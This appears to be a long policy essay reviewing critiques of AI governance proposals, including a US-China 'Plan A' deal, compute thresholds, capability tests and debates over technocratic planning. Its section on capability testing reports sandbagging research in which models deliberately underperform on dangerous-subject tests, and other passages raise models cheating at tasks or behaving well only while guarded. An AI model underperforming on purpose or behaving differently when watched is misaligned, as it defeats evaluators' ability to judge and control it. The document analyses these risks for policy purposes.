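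Krier's objection is stronger against the caps. Suppose one company would earn $5 million from another thousand chips and its rival would earn $2 million. The rival sells its permits to the first company, and regulators don't need to know either figure. But regulators can't learn from these trades whether they should have issued twice as many permits. The plan is right that tradable permits are friendly to markets, but somebody still has to choose the total. An unregulated market wouldn't produce the right total either, because chip prices don't include the risk of an AI takeover.

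Compulsory publication would also discourage some discoveries. Krier says companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to give them away. The authors call this "a feature, not a bug", because they want algorithms to improve slowly. But some of the undiscovered algorithms might have been safer than the ones already in use.

Publication wouldn't reveal everything, either. In the discussion under the rebuttal, a defender of the plan concedes that most training data would stay in a database that only AIs could fully examine. One reader who wants to catch models cheating at their tasks would rather have a copy of the finished model than the code and data, but Plan A would ban companies from releasing copies of new models.

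### Eisenhower, Normandy and von Neumann

Krier also dislikes scenarios as a way of making policy. He thinks they fix too many assumptions and that the detail makes a story seem more coherent than it is. Plan A answers with Dwight Eisenhower's line, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." It says its writers often found that an idea they liked was inconsistent with another part of the plan, so they had to choose between the two.

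President Eisenhower used the line in 1957, in a speech to executives who would help run the government in an emergency. He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way people planned for it. This is a good defence of writing Plan A but a weaker defence of following it, and Krier says he has nothing against preparing. Writing out a scenario can also expose its contradictions without exposing its false assumptions, since a consistent scenario can still be wrong about China, for example.

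The comparison with Normandy is less convincing. By June 1944 the Allies had already made large landings in North Africa, Sicily and mainland Italy. Eisenhower was also in command, so he could order changes when events departed from the plan. Nobody has run a deal like Plan A before, and the plan stresses that nobody would command it. When the deal went wrong, two rival governments would have to agree on what to do next.

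Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts for the project, calls the result an "optimistic forecast". Readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. His main example is the date in the title, which could be the best outcome the authors can imagine or just the best they think they can get. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people hand over power in 2040. He would prefer a much slower handover, because he thinks this is too soon for most people to understand what is happening and consent to it. He told the authors to remove every date after the start of the deal.

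The plan blurred description and recommendation, as its authors concede, and they wrote a supplement to separate the two. Zvi reports that they would also like a slower handover, but he defends the dates because a story without any would have looked evasive. Ngo is right about the later dates, because the pace after 2030 should depend on research results and elections that the authors can't know.

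Some of the figures have already changed. In Alexander's July introduction, the American dividend started at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035. In the version Hamamoto read in October, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. Economists have doubted the growth these sums depend on, which is about 50 per cent in 2032 alone. Zvi also thinks the growth forecast is too optimistic, but argues that slower growth would barely change the recommendations. That seems fair for the chip controls, though a government that had promised the dividend would have a serious problem.

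Ngo's other complaint is that the plan takes hostility between the United States and China for granted. He compares its reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States. Ngo thinks von Neumann trusted an abstract argument about what rivals must do and overlooked many practical reasons why neither side struck first. He worries that people who describe AI as a race will help make it one, and he would begin with regulation at home.

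The comparison is a little harsh, because von Neumann wanted a war and the plan calls for a treaty. But the point about knowledge is a good one. A theory of how states behave leaves out much of what their leaders worry about, such as unrest at home. Larsen replied that people in Washington already talk about a race, so a plan has to start from there. In August 2026, though, the project wrote that it might be good to begin with domestic regulation and build up to an international deal, which meant it had changed the order of its steps within about a month.

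### Who decides, and who can watch?

While Krier finds Plan A too detailed, the blogger 1a3orn thinks it lacks detail where it matters most. 1a3orn's example, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. Such an AI could be very valuable, but it could also learn something dangerous after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators want to allow the research and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

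Plan A's general rule is that the world bans whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. 1a3orn objects that this isn't a procedure, and that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes by strength. Without a procedure, 1a3orn warns, they could face "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Plan A gives a dollar figure for the dividend in 2035 but no voting rule for the body that would govern AI.

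One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better idea, and think even a loose arrangement would be better than none. This reasonably answers the charge of central planning, since it leaves governments free to work out the rules as they learn. But 1a3orn doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the US would probably be unacceptable to China, a conflict that more knowledge would not remove.

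It would help with another of 1a3orn's worries. Radar can detect a missile launch, so each nuclear power knows what would provoke the other. But a government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell it that a rival's AI was becoming dangerous. It might destroy data centres over a false alarm, or for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. China, for example, might decide that it could manage without the chips better than the United States could.

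1a3orn's objection about surveillance concerns government power. Governments would have physical access to whatever passed through the data centres, and the authors expect most of the economy to run on AI. They propose that providers keep no record of some private conversations. But 1a3orn points out that the strongest form of this protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, while up to 100 billion, a million times as much, could run without it.

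Alexander answers the general charge by comparing the chip rules to American rules on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, keep records and accept inspections, and nobody calls this a dystopia. He guesses that the rules would make AI chips one of the most tightly regulated industries but would barely affect most people's freedom. He adds that OpenAI already reviews alarming conversations and considers reporting them to the police.

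The comparison works for counting chips, but inspecting a pharmacy doesn't give officials access to what its customers say and write. The authors give a better answer in their direct reply to 1a3orn, where they say that Plan A would still work if far more conversations went unrecorded, and that governments and companies could abuse AI even more easily without a deal. In their response to Krier, they add that the American government can already look inside data centres whenever it likes, and that Plan A's monitoring would let the public and other countries see more of what the government sees.

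Alexander admits a weakness in this defence. A less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on releasing new models, and drop the parts that spread it, such as compulsory publication. One of 1a3orn's readers argues more generally that for any plan that protects the public, there is a similar plan without the protection, and the governments carrying it out would prefer that one. In James Scott's account of land registers, officials used records made for collecting tax to change who could use the land, which gives some reason to take this concern seriously.

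### Would either government sign?

Friedman mainly objects that the plan treats the deal as a problem of inspection, when it is mostly a problem of bargaining. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead kept the United States ahead, Beijing would see it as containment.

He also thinks the plan relies on each country having the other's strengths. The United States would suddenly have to direct private industry as China does, despite its courts, Congress and states. China would have to tolerate independent auditors and public criticism. Outside experts could supply some of the technical knowledge that regulators lack, but Friedman says this would leave "principal-agent and commitment problems untouched", meaning that officials could still pursue their own aims and governments could still break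 their promises.

The authors expect China to want a deal because it is losing the race, and to realise this as AI improves. 1a3orn isn't so sure, because China was only about eight months behind in AI in the summer of 2026 and led the United States in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. One author conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to sign. Even so, both governments would have to be worried enough at the same time. Zvi thinks that might happen, because many agreements look impossible until a crisis makes them attractive.

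Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back. He is willing to treat Plan A as a possible distant endpoint. The plan's own verification experts give him some support. By his account, they say that core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is not on track, yet the scenario reaches near-total accounting of chips in about three years. Engineers might close this gap in knowledge by developing the missing inspection and monitoring devices, but the devices wouldn't give either government a reason to sign an agreement.

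### How near is superintelligence?

Vitalik Buterin thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and how much it will matter. Critics call Plan A naive about cooperation and a threat to freedom. But he says they don't find it naive to assume that superintelligence will go well by default, and don't seem to fear that it will concentrate power. He thinks their position makes sense only if AI is a normal technology.

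One of the plan's authors told a reader much the same, calling nearly every other disagreement "downstream" of this one. Zvi agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, though he expects it soon. Krier rejects this explanation of the disagreement. He thinks people's reactions depend more on whether they fear AIs, companies or governments taking over.

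Buterin's diagnosis fits some of the critics well. Krier doubts that robots will replace nearly all labour as quickly as the plan assumes. Ramez Naam, who calls the plan well-intentioned but "profoundly authoritarian", would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very fast and escape control. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the models of 2026 safe. Larsen replied that the plan is to keep scaling until AI reaches the level of top experts, and only then pause. These disputes would mostly disappear if everyone agreed that superintelligence was a few years away, and events may settle that question. In August 2026 the project judged that AI was advancing about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

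But agreement about timing wouldn't produce a voting rule or protect anyone's privacy. Those problems would be more serious, because whoever controlled the deal would control something much more powerful. One reader of the rebuttal to Krier wrote that they "very much believe in" superintelligence, which is partly why Plan A worries them.

Some of the sharpest doubts about what the planners could know come from people who expect superintelligence. A commenter on Zvi's review thinks millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce a superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. That would make the ceiling very hard to hold. Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to settle on wrong answers, and to continue when the honest answer would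 be to stop. At best, he thinks, Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development. Plan A includes such a shutdown among its alternatives, as Plan S, and one of its authors wrote in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Soares's objection applies to the step that the rest of the plan is meant to make safe. Regulators in 2040 would have to decide whether to trust the AIs, relying largely on research those AIs had helped to do. Ten years of experiments would give regulators far more evidence than anyone has now, but they would still have to judge whether AIs that behaved well under guard would keep doing so once nobody could switch them off.

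## What do compute caps and capability thresholds leave out?

Plan A's regulators would eventually have to judge whether an AI deserves trust. The laws and treaties drafted so far mostly start with something easier to judge, which is how much computation went into training it. They use compute thresholds, quantities of computation that trigger a law's or treaty's rules. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. An H100 chip can do about a thousand trillion of these a second.

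Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants hard limits on the amount of computation used for AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he points out that a neural network is mostly an enormous set of numbers that nobody can interpret, so inspectors can't tell what a model might do by examining it. He thinks limiting the abilities of such software worldwide is virtually impossible, but he calls the computation behind it "much, much easier to control".

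He is right about the hardware. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips, and Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. The largest successful training run on chips spread across different places reached only about 0.1 per cent of a leading model's scale. Companies also know roughly how much computation a run will take before they start it. Computation makes AI legible in Scott's sense, much as the Prussian timber tables made forests legible.

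### Where the lines are

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training computation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

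Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. If Meta had stopped after 4.1 trillion tokens, the model would have stayed just below that threshold. Crossing California's threshold of 10^26 would have taken about 41 trillion tokens.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it |
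|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP of training | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the company must notify regulators, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP of training, including later fine-tuning | The company must publish information about the model and report critical incidents; those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
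| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP of training | Training needs approval and monitoring above the lower figure and is illegal above the higher one |
| Proposal by Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP of training, and 10^20 FLOP per second when running | Both are hard limits |

The last two proposals both aim to prevent superintelligence, but one would allow a thousand times as much training computation as the other. The draft treaty would ban training another Llama 3.1, while Aguirre's cap would allow a model trained with 26 times as much computation as Llama 3.1. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

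Even the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP may not be safe. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. If that is roughly right, a training method as efficient as the brain could produce a system with human abilities without exceeding the limit.

### What the number misses

Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index that combines many tests:

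| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold, while the two Chinese models at the bottom are below it despite being much more capable than GPT-4. Grok 4 apparently took more than a hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.2 to reach about the same score.

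Part of the saving comes from designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and only those count in the formula. With 36 trillion training tokens, this gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the total would be five times the threshold.

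Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main argument was that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon be wrong. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. The smaller model took an estimated fifth of the computation to train.

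Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a modest use of thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they think it is a good first filter because regulators can check it easily and early, and it exempts most developers from scrutiny. They think regulators should then test the models above the threshold before deciding what their developers must do.

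This argument works well for the EU and California, whose thresholds mostly trigger paperwork and testing. The EU can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, and a company above it can argue that its model poses none. The argument is weaker for a ban, because a ban leaves no second stage to correct the filter's mistakes. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which partly makes up for this.

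Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model, although many models do better when they reason for longer. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. Qwen3 would therefore need to process 108 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, one company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all of them.

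Aguirre's second cap limits each system to 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. But the cap defines a system as connected networks and software, so somebody has to decide what counts as connected. A thousand AI agents that occasionally email one another could count as one system or a thousand.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model, to train several small ones. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and still beat GPT-4o on a test of competition mathematics. An appendix to Keep the Future Human counts the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total. This covers distillation in principle, but an inspector would need to know which model supplied the examples and how much computation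 was used to train it. Epoch AI lists no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The appendix also leaves out trial models that are trained and then discarded, so a company could run a long and expensive search without any of it counting.

Some dangerous systems never come near a threshold. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported setting a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on their company's server, it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the new molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of his essay, Aguirre accepts that narrow systems can be superhuman at their task while staying far below his caps. He would deal with the danger by restricting which powerful systems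 companies may release to the public.

Regulators can also set a lower threshold for a dangerous subject, but only if someone has thought of the danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

### How long would a cap hold?

If a cap binds only some developers, the others will eventually reach the same level. One way to estimate how long this takes is to measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177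 days behind.

Other measures put the gap at several months:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October.
- A British government institute found a gap of four to seven months on hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

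If the United States capped only its own companies at the level of today's public models, Chinese developers might catch up within three to ten months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think it would gain perhaps a couple of years.

The real delay could be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers who are behind learn from those ahead, including by distillation, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped. But once a company has released a model's weights, no later cap can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year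 or less earlier.

### Testing for the danger itself

Computation is an indirect measure of what a model can do, so many people would rather set a threshold on the capabilities themselves. AI companies already do this in their safety policies. A company might ask a model hard questions about viruses, have it try to break into a test network, or compare beginners who use it with beginners who use only the internet. If the results cross a line the company has set, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

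These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they show only whether a model succeeded under particular conditions. A model that fails may succeed with better instructions, more time or extra tools, and one that passes a written virology exam may be little help in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. The company said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

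Developers have reasons to influence test results. They want high scores on public leaderboards, and Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on one leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The gap between open and closed models is also wider on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. But a company facing a capability threshold would want low scores on dangerous subjects. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on ordinary ones. Those models were following instructions, but a more capable model might hide an ability for its own reasons.

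Tests also become outdated as models improve. Cloutier and colleagues write that every benchmark "is a product of a particular era", and consider it a mistake to judge models from different years with the same set of benchmarks. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, the top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. If a law named a test like that, the test would soon no longer measure anything useful.

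### A ban that may cover today's AI

Lawmakers can describe a capability in words instead of naming a test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill they introduced in September 2026 that has not become law. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

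*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because an AI would only have to match humans. The summary doesn't say which humans set the standard, so someone could argue that the best models of late 2026 already match an average adult on a broad range of mental tasks.

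The bill goes further by banning any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds hacking and being able to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

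Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that these words describe AI that companies already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with the research. People could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

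The charge seems right on the wording that Reason quotes. The bill would also ban possession of such a system, which could affect anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model. Sanders and Casar might not mind if the bill covered the leading models, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway. But Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a pause until regulators write rules is much milder than a permanent ban with prison terms. Even some people who want strong regulation think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

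A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross 10^26 FLOP, even if the number is a poor guide to danger, but it can't do the same for whether its model will be able to "deceive humans". Most chatbots can already write a convincing lie if asked. The bill's sponsors could make it clearer by having the new department define each trait through tests, with figures it could update, but the department would face all the usual problems with tests.

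### When is a crude measure good enough?

Many useful laws rely on crude measures. A drink-driving limit ignores differences in how well people handle alcohol, but police can check it at the roadside and drivers can't change what alcohol does to reaction times. AI companies, by contrast, constantly work to get more capability from each unit of compute. A compute threshold is therefore good enough for deciding which models to examine this year, as long as somebody can also examine a suspicious model below it, but it's a much riskier basis for a permanent ban. The draft treaty's low limit reduces that risk but would also block many models that would probably have been harmless.

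A threshold can also change what companies build, as the timber tables changed what foresters planted. Companies might shift computation from training a model to running it, or stop training just short of the threshold. Regulators can watch for this by testing a sample of models below the threshold, which would also show how quickly the threshold was going out of date.

Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would keep it up to date, but it would cover more and more people. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 in about four and a half years to cover equally capable models. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14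 million today. A run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000 at the same prices, or roughly $30,000 by then if computation keeps getting 30 per cent cheaper each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives. A regulator that started with a few large companies would then be dealing with university departments and hobbyists.

Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the field, for example by covering whichever models used the most computation in a given year. This would keep the number of regulated developers manageable. But as the leading models improved, models with older levels of ability would no longer be scrutinized, even if those abilities were still dangerous. A moving threshold suits rules about new and poorly understood models better than rules about, for example, help with biological weapons.

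The existing laws differ in how easily officials can update them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European method is faster, which helps when algorithms improve suddenly, but it also means companies need to lobby fewer people. Regulators could guard against that by tightening a threshold at once when a test reveals a danger, but loosening it only after publishing their evidence and waiting several months. The old limit would apply in the meantime, so companies would gain nothing by prolonging the debate.

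## Is AI safety a form of technocratic planning?

Better thresholds would not satisfy critics who object to experts deciding in advance how a technology should develop. These critics call much of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing catastrophes, technocratic planning, but they mean different things by it. A critic who thinks regulators are ignorant may be happy to leave AI to a few companies, while one who fears concentrated power would not be.

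### Do regulators know enough?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the argument that owes most to Hayek. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop AI without asking first. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which developers would need a regulator's approval, because he thinks it stops people from learning by trial and error. He also thinks global bans are futile because countries won't give up abilities that their rivals are building. He prefers that governments keep talking and develop solutions as problems appear, but he accepts precaution for a few uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

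In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (April 2025), Thierer asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI regulation. The next month the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In September Thierer told a House subcommittee that Congress should promptly write a national framework for AI. This position is slightly awkward for an admirer of Hayek, because if no single authority knows how to regulate AI, that is a reason to let states try different rules and compare the results. Thierer's side can answer that companies can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may end up making the rules for everyone.

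By June 2026 Thierer was arguing against nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of each big AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes. Thierer replied in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets are "a discovery process" and that officials who owned AI companies would have to pick winners. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, and Kahn concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that it had to be abolished.

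Alfred Kahn's experience at the Civil Aeronautics Board is a good argument against letting officials choose which AI companies survive. It is a weaker argument against safety rules, because the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft and pilots after the board closed.

Some writers go further than Thierer. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the free-market research centre ICLE, argues that no level of government can regulate AI effectively. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* relies on Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. The dispersed-knowledge argument is too broad if it covers every rule. A regulator doesn't need to know how hospitals should use AI before requiring a company to report that its model helped someone attack one. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, more usefully asks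 where each risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point.

People can hold this view and still expect superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Wiblin interviewed, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He still thinks most proposals for governing it are premature, and would wait for the problem to take shape before regulating. Waiting is risky because people often misjudge fast trends. Winter and Bullock recall in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year, a rate that would make it about nine times as large after a decade.

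### Do markets correct their own mistakes?

Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, has more faith in technology than Thierer does. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that Hayek's knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". He describes a campaign against technology and life that goes by names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He also says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder".

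In Andreessen's account, markets correct mistakes because a seller whose customers stay away has to improve or go out of business. This works when the people harmed by a bad product are its customers and survive to choose another. But if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, the customer might be satisfied with the product while other people died. Lawsuits might bankrupt the AI company, but only after the epidemic. Andreessen's answer to such problems is more technology, such as vaccines. Yet doctors had a smallpox vaccine for about 170 years before governments approved the campaign that eradicated the disease.

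The manifesto also contains more planning than its praise of markets suggests. It calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". It endorses President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power stations by 2000, although such stations have one of the worst records for cost overruns. Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he believes in local knowledge. But his confidence that technology can solve any material problem is close to the faith Scott called high modernism, with entrepreneurs in place of officials.

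He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. On 1 January 2026 a16z reposted a 2023 conversation between its founders, Horowitz and Andreessen, about the manifesto. In August 2025 the firm also helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI.

### Who would control the technology?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worries more about power than about lost innovation. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that July. The white paper proposed safety standards for "frontier" models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Some of its authors explain in Lawfare that they meant highly capable models that might, for example, evade human control or help people get weapons of mass destruction.

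Howard points out that these models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens, so nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can adapt to any purpose and use to build the next one. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone else would try to steal a model, take control of a company that had one, or join the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore start a struggle that destroyed society.

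He would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and developers might have to publish how they built their models, just as food companies print nutrition labels.

Parts of this have dated badly. Howard wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, which looks far too low now that AI has proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. He expected people to evade limits on computation by pooling their home computers, but the biggest training runs on scattered chips are still tiny compared with those of the leading companies. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But companies now use new models to work on their own software before releasing them,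 so a model can do damage while it is still in development.

His fear of concentrated power has held up better, though licensing had little to do with the concentration. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new leading model now costs billions and that universities can hardly get access to the best systems. Konwinski also describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski complains that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

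Konwinski wants a research commons funded by public and charitable money, with enough computing power to work on leading models. This would also be a large planned project, but it would add a group that could disagree with the companies instead of removing one.

### A critic inside the field

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks critics of AI safety have noticed a real problem but describe it badly. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, also published as *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, Toner (2025) points out that people in AI safety tend to love technology and aren't especially cautious, since many will happily support something unlikely to succeed if the payoff is big enough.

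She finds a better description in Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, "a regulated, engineered world" that values stability and control. In a stasist system, people with new ideas have to justify them to boards and commissions. Postrel found stasists on both the left and the right. In the 1990s, for instance, some people opposed free trade to protect national sovereignty and others in the name of social justice.

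Toner doesn't think AI safety has to be stasist, but she sees the tendency in several places:

- Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against "black ball" inventions. It is probably her least favourite paper on existential risk.
- The long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and that one might be best.
- Attempts to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous technology in few hands.
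- The push in 2023 to license the training of leading models. The white paper offered licensing as one option among several, but people worried about existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. Toner helped run two workshops on how it could work, which concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.
- The habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", which means working backwards from the ending they want. Toner thinks this is a fine way to think about strategy but that it is a mistake to fixate on one outcome.

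The last of these is the closest to a criticism of designed endgames. Toner says nearly all the theories of victory she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and that people usually put off working out what happens next. Plan A avoids both faults, since it keeps several companies going and describes the world afterwards in great detail, but it still works backwards from a chosen ending.

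Toner accepts most of the dangers that led people to these proposals. Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, AI systems could take over, or people could gradually lose the ability to steer their own future. She wouldn't call a world dynamic if AIs invented and traded while humans were dead or powerless. If black balls exist, she thinks humanity is probably finished. But she expects many inventions to be dark grey balls, meaning the danger depends on how society handles them. People who treat every grey ball as black will accept remedies that do terrible damage in a world with no black balls.

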